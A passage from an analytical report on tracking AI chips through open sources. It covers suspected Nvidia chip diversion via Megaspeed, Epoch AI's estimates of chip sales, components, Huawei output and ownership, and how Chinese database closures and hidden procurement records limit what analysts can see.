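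The missing chips could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia hadn't checked. Epoch AI allowed that Megaspeed might have diverted none. The comparison also depended on Nvidia's own inspections, so trade data alone would not have revealed a gap.

US officials had similar suspicions before the press coverage. In September 2024 an official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection, but they had no conclusive evidence that the company had sent chips to China.

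Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The New York Times later reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had continued to receive large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia argued that it had permission from the Commerce Department, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

In December 2026 Reuters described 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering Nvidia hardware deals worth $13.3 billion. The approvals help explain the imports, though they aren't open sources. According to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba appears in two of the largest entries: a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy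 is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions an $804 million order from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker.

Both Alibaba entries record amendments to an agreement to provide computing services. That supports the view that Megaspeed was renting computing power to Chinese customers, which was often legal at the time. The documents don't identify the final users or show that any hardware reached China. Approval of a contract also doesn't show that anything was delivered, which may be why the $13.3 billion is so much larger than the recorded imports.

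Open records produced stronger physical evidence in Shanghai. In November 2026 Bloomberg found a serial number in loan documents for equipment at a data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. A Chinese company had used the equipment as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan. Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and identified a rack made by Taiwan's Gigabyte with 72 Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

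Gigabyte at first refused to name the buyer. A few days later it confirmed that it had sent the rack to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025, with the required permits and an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). This is good evidence that someone diverted the rack from Malaysia, but it doesn't prove that Megaspeed did, since the public accounts don't name the customer or explain how the rack reached Shanghai.

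### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has disputed much of this evidence. Its inquiry into Megaspeed found no diversion, and Megaspeed denies breaking any law. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once argued that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. The company says that illicit trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit". It told the Financial Times in 2025 that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense because Nvidia supports only authorized products.

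The rack in Shanghai is evidence against the argument about size, because a standard rack of that model can weigh more than 1,500 kg and one still reached China. The lack of support may make smuggled chips less useful, but buyers still paid large premiums for them. One broker in Epoch AI's list sold servers that had cost about $50 million for $103 million.

Nvidia's inspections are better evidence, but critics can point to the Malaysian broker who rented a data centre to fool inspectors. An inspection also shows only where the chips are that day, and the owner can move them later. Grunewald and Fist also argue that US law gives exporters a reason not to look too closely, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. But Nvidia has a commercial reason to prevent smuggling, because the US might respond to it by restricting sales to more countries, as it did in Southeast Asia in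 November 2026.

Nvidia's strongest objection is that purchases don't prove smuggling. Most of its Singapore revenue was for goods delivered elsewhere, and Megaspeed's imports could have supplied a legal rental business. But Nvidia and its partners hold much of the information that could settle such cases. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. Gigabyte's response shows why this would help, since the company could trace the Shanghai rack to its first buyer once it had the serial number.

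## Estimating the world's stock of AI chips from company filings

Customs records are a poor way to count chips, but analysts can estimate how many have been sold worldwide using the revenue that Nvidia and most of its competitors must report to shareholders. Epoch AI did so in Chip Sales, a dataset released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice New York City's average consumption.

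A later edition of the dataset covers about 20 million H100-equivalents, over 10 million of them sold in 2025. Two more datasets followed in spring 2026. Chip Owners assigns the chips to the companies that hold them, and Chip Components compares the number of chips with the supply of parts needed to make them.

These totals measure computing power in H100 equivalents, not the number of physical chips. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Counts of physical chips can also vary, depending on whether they count whole chips or the pieces of silicon inside them, called dies. Nvidia's most popular Blackwell system is a rack of 72 chips with two dies each. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investment firm's inventory, counts such a rack as 72 GPUs. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has counted the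 dies separately, which would make it 144. The rack has about as much computing power as 180 H100s.

The table gives some of Epoch AI's main estimates in both units where possible.

| What Epoch AI estimated | Physical chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025 | – | About 20 million | – |
| Google's own chips (TPUs) at the end of 2025 | – | Almost 4 million | 3.1–4.5 million H100-equivalents |
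| Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 | 1.4 million | About 930,000 | – |
| Huawei's Ascend chips made in 2025 | About 800,000 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 H100-equivalents |
| TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 | About 800,000 | 2 million | – |

The stock is growing so quickly that these figures soon go out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extrapolating that rate through 2026 would put the year's sales at about 25 million H100-equivalents, more than the entire stock at the start of the year.

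H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried to account for memory and the speed at which chips exchange data as well. It found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

### From revenue to a number of chips

Suppose a company reports $40 billion of revenue from its data-centre business in one quarter. The business also sells networking equipment and software, so an analyst first has to estimate how much of the revenue came from chips. If chips made up 80%, chip revenue was $32 billion. At an average price of $30,000 per chip, the company sold about 1.07 million chips.

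The company published only the first of these numbers. If the share from chips is between 70% and 90%, and the price is between $25,000 and $40,000, the estimate ranges from 0.7 million to 1.44 million chips. Uncertainty about the price matters more than uncertainty about the share. With the share fixed at 80%, the price range gives 0.8 to 1.28 million chips. With the price fixed at $30,000, the range of shares gives 0.93 to 1.2 million.

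The analyst also needs to know which models the company sold, because they differ in price and speed. Suppose 40% of the chip revenue came from H100s at $24,000 each and 60% from Blackwells at $36,000. The company then sold 533,000 of each, still 1.07 million in total. If a Blackwell is worth 2.5 H100s, the quarter's sales come to 1.87 million H100-equivalents. Reversing the split gives 1.16 million chips but only 1.69 million H100-equivalents, so an analyst who got the split backwards would overestimate the number of chips and underestimate their computing power.

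For Nvidia, much of this information is public. In the financial year ending in January 2025, it reported $115.3 billion of data-centre revenue, of which $102.3 billion was for computing rather than networking. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of computing revenue comes from hardware. It splits the revenue between chip models using what Nvidia's executives have told investors, such as that Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of one quarter's computing revenue.

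Prices are harder to establish. Press and analyst reports put an H100 at $20,000 to $40,000, and often don't specify whether the price is for a bare chip or includes part of a server. For most of its estimates, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, as it did for smuggled chips, and reports a 90% interval. The interval typically runs from about two-thirds of the median to about 1.5 times the median.

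Revenue leaves out chips that a company has made but not sold. When the US government restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $1.9 billion loss on its unsold stock. Companies value unsold stock at its production cost, so Epoch AI divided the loss by its estimate of what each H20 cost to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. Nvidia also had around 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, according to Reuters.

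### Nvidia's own totals

In late 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang disclosed how many chips the company had shipped through October, excluding China, which gave analysts some actual figures to check their estimates against. He reported 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting dies, and each Blackwell chip has two, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

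The model's total is only about 2% too low, partly because its errors go in opposite directions. It has about 8% too many Hoppers and 15% too few Blackwells. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the model's total computing power is about 7% below the total implied by Huang's figures.

The match for Hoppers is weaker evidence than it appears, because Nvidia's Hopper figure is no longer an independent test of the model. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that a bug had made its code use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the estimate of Hopper sales above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

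Huang put revenue from the 4 million Hopper chips at $100 billion, or $25,000 each, while Epoch AI's calculation from Nvidia's accounts gives about $126 billion. The difference is unexplained, though rounding and revenue from servers could account for some of it. The Blackwell comparison is a better test because Epoch AI did not adjust its estimate to close the gap there. An error of 15% is good for an estimate based largely on press reports of prices.

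### Chips without a market price

The largest cloud companies also design chips for their own use. Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) had no ordinary selling price before 2026, when Google and Broadcom planned to start selling them to other companies. But Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a listed company that helps design them, so Epoch AI can start its estimate from Broadcom's revenue.

Broadcom made about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 financial year. It said that around 65% of its AI revenue came from custom chips, which would be $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. To get the price of a TPU, Epoch AI estimates what the chip costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. If a chip costs $5,000 to make and Broadcom keeps 60% of the selling price, Google pays $5,000 ÷ 0.4, or $12,500. At a 50% margin the price would be $10,000, and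 at 65% about $14,300.

Google has several kinds of TPU, and outsiders know little about how many of each it buys. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions, mainly to reflect faster switches to new TPU models. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but their estimated computing power by 36%.

Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to estimate. Amazon designs them largely in-house and rents them out through its cloud business, so analysts cannot work out the total from a sale price or a large supplier's accounts. (Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that Amazon was exploring direct sales, according to Digital Applied (2026).) The Trainium estimate in the first edition of Chip Sales started instead from two data-centre campuses that Amazon had built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Satellite images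 and Amazon's statements suggested that the campuses held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Assuming that these were roughly half of all the Trainium2s in use, the researchers estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

Some evidence supported the assumed share. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 had grown 150% in one quarter, soon after the campuses began operating, so the campuses probably held more than half of the rented chips. But nobody outside Amazon knew how many chips it used itself or rented to other customers.

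On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed", referring to its Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI cut its estimate to that figure in March. Its first estimate had been 1.8 times too high, and even the low end of its range was well above Amazon's number.

The estimate was probably wrong about both the number of chips at the two campuses and their share of Amazon's total. Epoch AI later lowered its count for the campuses to just over 1 million, and if Amazon's total is right, they held about 74% of the chips rather than half. The lower count accounts for a factor of about 1.26 and the higher share for a factor of about 1.42, which multiply to about 1.8. Satellite images could help correct the count but not the share.

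You et al. had also considered an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley, based on manufacturing data, that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be produced in 2025. They thought it looked too low. After Amazon's announcement, Epoch AI put 2025 deliveries at about 1.1 million.

An error like this has a limited effect on the world total, but it is serious for an analyst interested in Amazon or Anthropic. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the computing power of an H100, so the 1.1 million chips that Epoch AI removed were equivalent to about 730,000 H100s, or 5% of the original estimate of 15 million.

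### Checking chips against their components

Every advanced AI chip needs parts that only a few companies make, so the supply of those parts limits how many chips can be made. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers three. Logic wafers, made mostly by the Taiwanese company TSMC, are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into processor dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes in stacks placed next to the processor. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor, in a TSMC process known as CoWoS.

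For each type of chip, Epoch AI multiplies the quantity of parts in each chip by the number of chips made, allowing for parts ruined during manufacturing. It then compares this demand with the world's supply. It estimates the supply of wafers from TSMC's revenue, memory from the memory makers' revenue and market shares, and packaging from industry reports of TSMC's capacity. Because manufacturers use the parts weeks before they sell the finished chip, Epoch AI assigns most of the demand for parts to the quarter before the sale.

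In 2025, chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, 87% of the packaging capacity and 10% of the advanced logic wafers. These shares help check the chip counts, because a share above 100% would mean that at least one of the estimates was wrong. Epoch AI puts the probability that its estimated demand exceeds supply at about 5% for memory in 2025 and about 0% for packaging. The wafer supply is a much weaker check, because the chip counts could be several times too high and still fit within it.

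Epoch AI's component check is independent of Chip Sales only in its figures for component supply. It takes the number of chips directly from Chip Sales, along with all the assumptions about revenue, price and product mix behind that number. For TPUs the two methods share even more, since estimated costs of wafers, memory and packaging also determine the price in the revenue model.

This makes the check better at finding overestimates than underestimates. If Chip Sales had missed a million chips, their components would show up as unattributed supply, but so would unused factory capacity and parts bought by other companies. Moderate overestimates could also pass. The 1.1 million Trainium2s that Epoch AI removed would each have needed about 96 gigabytes of HBM, for a total of $1.1–2.1 billion at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. About $3.5 billion of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025 was unattributed,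 so the check probably wouldn't have caught the mistake even if Epoch AI had counted all those chips as delivered to Amazon in a single year.

Other analysts' figures are close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. SemiWiki, an industry website, estimated that Google's TPUs accounted for 13% of packaging demand in 2025, the same as Epoch AI. This match is weaker evidence because Epoch AI's figures for total packaging capacity also come largely from SemiWiki. JP Morgan's estimate for Broadcom, which accounts for most of the Google comparison, was about 19% higher than Epoch AI's for TPUs, possibly because it included chips for other customers.

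In the last quarter of 2024, 36% of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, was unattributed. US restrictions on selling this memory to China took effect at the end of that quarter, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung had shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December alone. The unattributed share fell to 15% in the next quarter. This timing is good evidence of stockpiling in China, but the unattributed share alone doesn't show who bought the memory.

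### Huawei's Ascend chips

None of these methods works well for Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. It is private and doesn't publish sales figures for its Ascend chips, so Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates of how many it makes, which differ by a factor of four for 2025. The figures below are for physical chips of two models, the 910B and the faster 910C.

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total for 2025 |
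|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | About 300,000 | – |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | About 200,000 | About 600,000 | About 800,000 |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping US export controls and takes a position close to the Commerce Department's. It treats 800,000 chips as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimates. But Epoch AI uses the same number as its best estimate, and two firms had published totals of at least 700,000.

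The estimates may differ partly because they count different chips. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure covers only chips made entirely in China. Huawei relied on processor dies from TSMC and imported memory until the US tightened its rules. If it built many of its 2025 chips from stockpiled foreign parts, both the low figure and the high ones could be right.

Analysts also disagree because they infer production from different limits. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* starts from factory capacity. It conservatively estimates that SMIC, which makes dies for Huawei, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. In its baseline scenario, Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them. By this estimate SMIC can make more than enough dies, but a working AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI identifies as Huawei's main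 constraint until around 2028.

The reported stockpile makes the higher estimates more plausible. A 910B uses four stacks of HBM. If a 910C needs eight, Epoch AI's 800,000 chips would require about 5.6 million stacks, fewer than the 7 million that Samsung reportedly shipped in one month. But some of Samsung's stacks probably went to other companies, and the shipment estimate isn't independent support because it comes from SemiAnalysis, the firm whose production figures Epoch AI prefers.

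Epoch AI says it gives more weight to SemiAnalysis because the firm specializes in chips and its figures are much more detailed. This is reasonable, though detailed figures can still be wrong. The Commerce Department may have confidential information, but it administers the export controls and has an interest in showing that they work.

Converting Huawei's chips to H100-equivalents adds more uncertainty. Published speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes the chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

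Epoch AI's interval for Huawei is narrower than most of its others, including the one for TPUs, although the Huawei number is contested and the evidence for it is much weaker. A total of only 200,000 Huawei chips would supply roughly 70,000 H100-equivalents if all were 910Bs, or 150,000 if all were 910Cs, and both figures are far outside the interval. The interval seems to reflect uncertainty around the analysts' figures that Epoch AI chose, but not the possibility that it chose the wrong ones.

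AI chip sales are easier to estimate when a company discloses its total chip sales, as another Chinese designer, Cambricon, does. The company is listed in Shanghai, and its 2025 annual report gives sales of 117,436 chips of all kinds. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,000 small chips for other devices to estimate that about 110,000 were Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. Each has about a quarter of the computing power of an H100, although the chip's speed is uncertain.

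The dispute over Huawei has little effect on the world total, since 530,000 is about 5% of the H100-equivalents sold in 2025. It has a much larger effect on estimates of China's capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in the past year as the leading source of computing power in China. If the Commerce Department's figure were the correct total, that claim would need rechecking.

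### How much of the stock has a known owner

Chip Owners begins with the totals in Chip Sales and divides them among buyers. TPUs and Trainium chips are easy to assign, because Google and Amazon held nearly all of their own chips at the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue but doesn't give each customer's share. Epoch AI divides this half using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the results to fit the companies' reported spending. For example, it raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13% because Meta's total investment was growing fast.

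Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, though its newsletter put the share at about two-thirds. Google has the most, with the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the total. Chinese companies own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

The best-documented buyer is CoreWeave, a US cloud company that had to describe its business in detail when it went public. Its filings show that it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of power capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, so Epoch AI used figures like this one to estimate how many chips it had added. Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of the year, or 852,000 H100-equivalents, including chips not yet installed. It then calculated that renting out the installed chips should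 have earned CoreWeave about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion the company reported.

Some chips known to have been produced have not been traced to an owner. Among Nvidia's chips, these account for roughly a quarter of the computing power, even after Epoch AI assigned some to CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese customers as a group. Subtracting other designers' chips from the world total leaves about 13 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia, so its untraced chips probably amount to a little over 3 million H100-equivalents, or about a sixth of the world's stock. Most of these may belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies. The rest include chips in research laboratories, ordinary businesses and government-backed projects outside the United States.

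Calling the other five-sixths "traced" also overstates what is known, because Epoch AI applied estimated shares to estimated totals and nobody has followed individual chips to their owners. Any error in the total or in a large buyer's share carries over to the residual, the chips with no known owner, where it is proportionally much bigger. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once as Oracle's and once in the residual, which had added around 1 million H100-equivalents. The mistake was 5% of the world total but about 30% of a residual of 3.3 million, which matters to anyone using the residual to judge whether a secret cluster could exist.

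### Ownership, location and use

A chip's owner may keep it in another country. US cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and Chip Owners counts their chips under the company's name wherever they are. Epoch AI leaves location out of the dataset and uses customs records to estimate it instead. It estimates that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in China, roughly double the share that Chinese companies own according to Chip Owners. Smuggled chips may explain much of the difference, since counting them would raise the ownership figure from just over 5% to around 8%. The two datasets also cover different periods.

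Even the exact location of a chip doesn't reveal who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in its database was in the United States and 15% in China, but warned that customers can use many of these machines remotely. Nvidia chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would be counted in neither China's ownership figure nor its location figure.

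OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) therefore describes ownership and usage as separate questions, and Epoch AI released a dataset on usage in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
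| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI was close to the top of this list while owning almost no chips. Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about a third of Google's chips, because Google also rents chips to customers and needs them for its search engine and advertising. The interval for Google DeepMind is wide because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among these uses. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because it owned most of the chips it used and kept nearly all of them at two known sites. That is changing, as SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

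## Removal, concealment and falsification of open sources

Analysts trust company filings more than most open sources, partly because executives who lie to shareholders can go to prison. A university that deletes a procurement notice, or a start-up that exaggerates its model's test scores, usually risks much less.

Denial means withholding or removing true information, and deception means supplying false or misleading information. Records can also mislead when nobody is trying to fool an analyst. A webmaster may lose old notices during a redesign, and a company may keep a building project quiet so that landowners don't raise their prices. Either can leave the same gap in the records as a deliberate attempt to hide information from foreigners, so analysts can rarely infer a motive from a gap alone.

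### Lost access to Chinese databases

In March 2021 several accounts that covered military affairs disappeared from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and the website cjdby.net closed its forums on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to Defense News' *China cracks down on online military posts* (2021). The PLA's official newspaper had just warned military enthusiasts against becoming unwitting tools of foreign intelligence services.

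Larger losses followed in 2022 and 2023. Wind, a financial data company, stopped letting clients outside mainland China use its register of companies, according to Bloomberg News' *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023). Qichacha, a company database that Wind partly owns, began requiring a Chinese phone number, and its competitor Tianyancha became inaccessible to users outside the mainland. On 1 April 2023 the academic database CNKI cut foreign subscribers off from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) cites an estimate that CNKI holds more than 90% of the scholarly publications produced in China. The restrictions also reached databases of patents and procurement documents, according to The Wall Street Journal's *China Locks Information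 on the Country Inside a Black Box*.

The company databases were probably the worst loss for anyone tracking AI, because they help establish who owns an unfamiliar supplier. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) notes that US exporters need the same information to comply with their government's chip controls. Readers outside China can also no longer easily check the citations to Qichacha in earlier US government reports, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023).

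The reasons for the restrictions are only partly known. China's internet regulator said it was reviewing CNKI's cybersecurity. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg News that Wind was following regulatory requirements. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that US think-tank studies had alarmed Beijing and partly prompted the restrictions, and it mentioned CSET among the think tanks. CSET's response, *Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data*, confirms that its access to CNKI changed but not why.

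Chinese officials had been worrying about open-source intelligence. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) describes a 2018 analysis on the website of China's state secrets agency which argued that big data blurs the line between confidential and ordinary information. In 2022 China's cabinet told officials to prevent leaks caused by "data aggregation", in which someone combines harmless records into a sensitive one. These documents make the Journal's account plausible, but they concern general policy and don't show why any particular database closed.

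The University of California's library service, CDL, reported in *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) that CNKI had restored access to its dissertations, census data and yearbooks by April 2024. The audit had never affected the university's access to CNKI's journals, although CNKI had removed some articles to check their copyright. This is consistent with ETO's statement that foreign organizations lost the journal data it used for its publication counts, because a library licence lets people read articles, whereas ETO needs millions of records in bulk.

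Some researchers also got access through private networks that made them appear to be in China, and others bought the data from sellers on the shopping site Taobao. Both methods carry legal risk. China's revised anti-espionage law covers documents and data related to national security but doesn't define national security. Victor Shih, a political scientist in San Diego, told The China Project that the law could cover even publicly available information. By definition, open-source intelligence also excludes records that an analyst can't lawfully obtain.

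### Telling removal from a broken website

A page that won't load may still be online. Brussee tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites from 14 countries and found that more than half were inaccessible from abroad. Only about 10% of the websites explicitly blocked foreign visitors. Most of the other failures came from slow international connections and badly maintained systems. The United States also blocks users in China from some government and military websites.

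*The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024) had earlier found deliberate blocking on 3% of the 517 most visited government websites. The difference doesn't prove that blocking tripled, because the earlier test covered only the most visited sites and blocking was concentrated in a few provinces.

Brussee and von Carnap also checked 3,863 links to documents that Chinese party and state bodies had put online in 2021. By July 2023, 22% of the links no longer worked. In most of these cases, the whole website was down or had changed its structure. The website worked normally but the document was missing for only 2% of all the links checked, or about 77. Some of those removals may have been routine, because China's leaders tell officials to clear out old material. But officials can also drop embarrassing documents during a redesign, so the 2%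 isn't an upper limit on deliberate removal.

Analysts can detect withheld documents when officials number them in sequence. If numbers 1 to 5 and 7 to 10 are public, number 6 probably exists and someone has withheld it. Brussee and von Carnap used such gaps to estimate that China's cabinet published 88% of its policy documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022. This method gives analysts a count of all the documents, which they usually lack, but it can't reveal what the missing ones contain.

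The Chinese government began publishing fewer documents on science, technology and innovation after 2017. The science ministry stopped publishing the value of its grants for major national projects after 2019, and by early 2024 it had not released its five-year plan for 2021–2025. These omissions affected Chinese readers as much as foreign ones.

### Missing and redacted procurement notices

In February 2026, CSET published a study of more than 9,000 PLA requests. Probasco and colleagues wrote that the requests were "no longer accessible online" but didn't say why. They left out references to individual documents for this reason and because the documents were sensitive, and they invited readers with questions to contact them.

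All the requests disappeared, which suggests that somebody closed or cleared the site that held them, since a buyer that let old notices expire would probably have left some online. The motive might have been administrative. Routine deletion could explain much of the disappearance, as the requests dated from 2023 and 2024 and many had deadlines only a few months away.

Other Chinese procurement records remained available. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) analyses Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice in which a military unit in Anhui sought a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek's models.

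A buyer can also publish a procurement notice but hide its own name. The Wire China found such redacted buyers in official procurement data and says they are generally sensitive, state-controlled organizations. It included them in its chart of Nvidia partners that supply China's military-industrial complex. Counting them as part of that complex is reasonable for the group but risky for any single buyer, which might be a police or intelligence body. Redaction can also draw attention to a purchase, because the notice still names the supplier and readers can tell that the buyer wanted secrecy.

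Some purchases are hard to find even though nobody has removed the records. The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls* reports that in late 2022 a PLA signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract worth 2.56 million yuan that included four Nvidia workstations. An analyst searching notice titles for computing equipment would miss it. The unit may have been hiding the workstations, or it may have included them because a new building needs computers and a single contract takes less work.

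The clearest case of notices disappearing after press coverage comes from Northwestern Polytechnical University. On 11 November 2026 Reuters reported that the university had bought two H200 chips, citing a 21 October notice on the university's website. The next day, AFP could no longer open that notice or another from 4 September about two more H200s. AFP gave no reason for the disappearance and had asked the university's schools for comment.

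Ordinary ageing is an unlikely explanation for the October notice. If 22% of links fail over about two years, the chance that a given link fails on a given day is only about one in 3,000. A temporary fault is much more likely, since Brussee and von Carnap found about 10% of government websites down when they tested them. An analyst could test for a fault by trying the link again a week later and checking whether the university's other notices from the same weeks still opened. If only the notices of chip purchases had disappeared, deliberate removal would be the best explanation, but it would still be unclear who ordered it. The timing is weaker evidence for the September notice, because Reuters hadn't mentioned it and it could have disappeared weeks earlier.

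### Data centres under other names

Western companies also hide their projects, mostly from competitors, landowners and local opponents. In 2018 officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data centre planned by a company called Sharka LLC, and declined to say who owned the company. Two months later the city revealed that the owner was Google. The Washington Post described the case in 2019 and found that Google had asked officials in several places to sign confidentiality agreements.

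Such agreements matter to analysts because local governments hold the building permits and utility records that outsiders can use to estimate a data centre's size. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop The Oregonian newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres used. The city gave up the following year and released figures showing that the data centres took more than a quarter of its supply.

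An unfamiliar name keeps a company out of searches for its owner, but the company still has to register, get permits and answer its phone. The Wire China used traces like these to investigate Changkuai, a Chinese server company that says it was founded in 2023. Changkuai's website registration number belongs to Hygon, a chip company on the Entity List. All ten of Changkuai's recent patent applications name the same three inventors, and those names also appear together on patents from Sugon, Hygon's top shareholder.

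Many people in China share a name, so any one of the three inventors could be a namesake. A match on all three is much less likely to be a coincidence, and the registration number comes from a separate government record. The Wire China found that another Nvidia partner, Rithmax, shared phone numbers with subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, and that at least 22 of its inventors had the same names as inventors at an Inspur subsidiary. The evidence for a close connection is strong in both cases, but it doesn't establish who controls the companies, since former colleagues could also have started a new business together.

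Rented computing power is harder to trace, because the user's name may not appear in any local record. Epoch AI finds large US data centres from satellite images and permits, but 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes it as saying that the arrangement between an AI company and a data centre's owner "is sometimes secret". Epoch AI's map covered only about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by November 2025. Much of the rest was missing because Epoch AI hadn't got to it, not because it was secret. However, some data centres, especially those that use less than 100 megawatts, are too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases, and Epoch AI warns that together these could hold a significant amount of computing power.

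### Proven false claims

Accusations of lying about chips and models are common, and many remain unresolved, including the claim that DeepSeek hid tens of thousands of chips. A finding by a court, regulator or official inquiry, or an admission by the company, is stronger evidence than an accusation.

In one of the best-known cases of falsification, Chen Jin, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented a signal-processing chip in 2003 called the Hanxin, which he claimed to have designed. An official investigation in 2006 found that he had faked his results, and the university dismissed him. Press reports said he had bought chips from Motorola and had the brand name scraped off. Experts had attended the launch, but the fraud lasted three years because they had judged a demonstration without examining the chip.

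US regulators have punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false and misleading statements. Neither was developing a leading model, and both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

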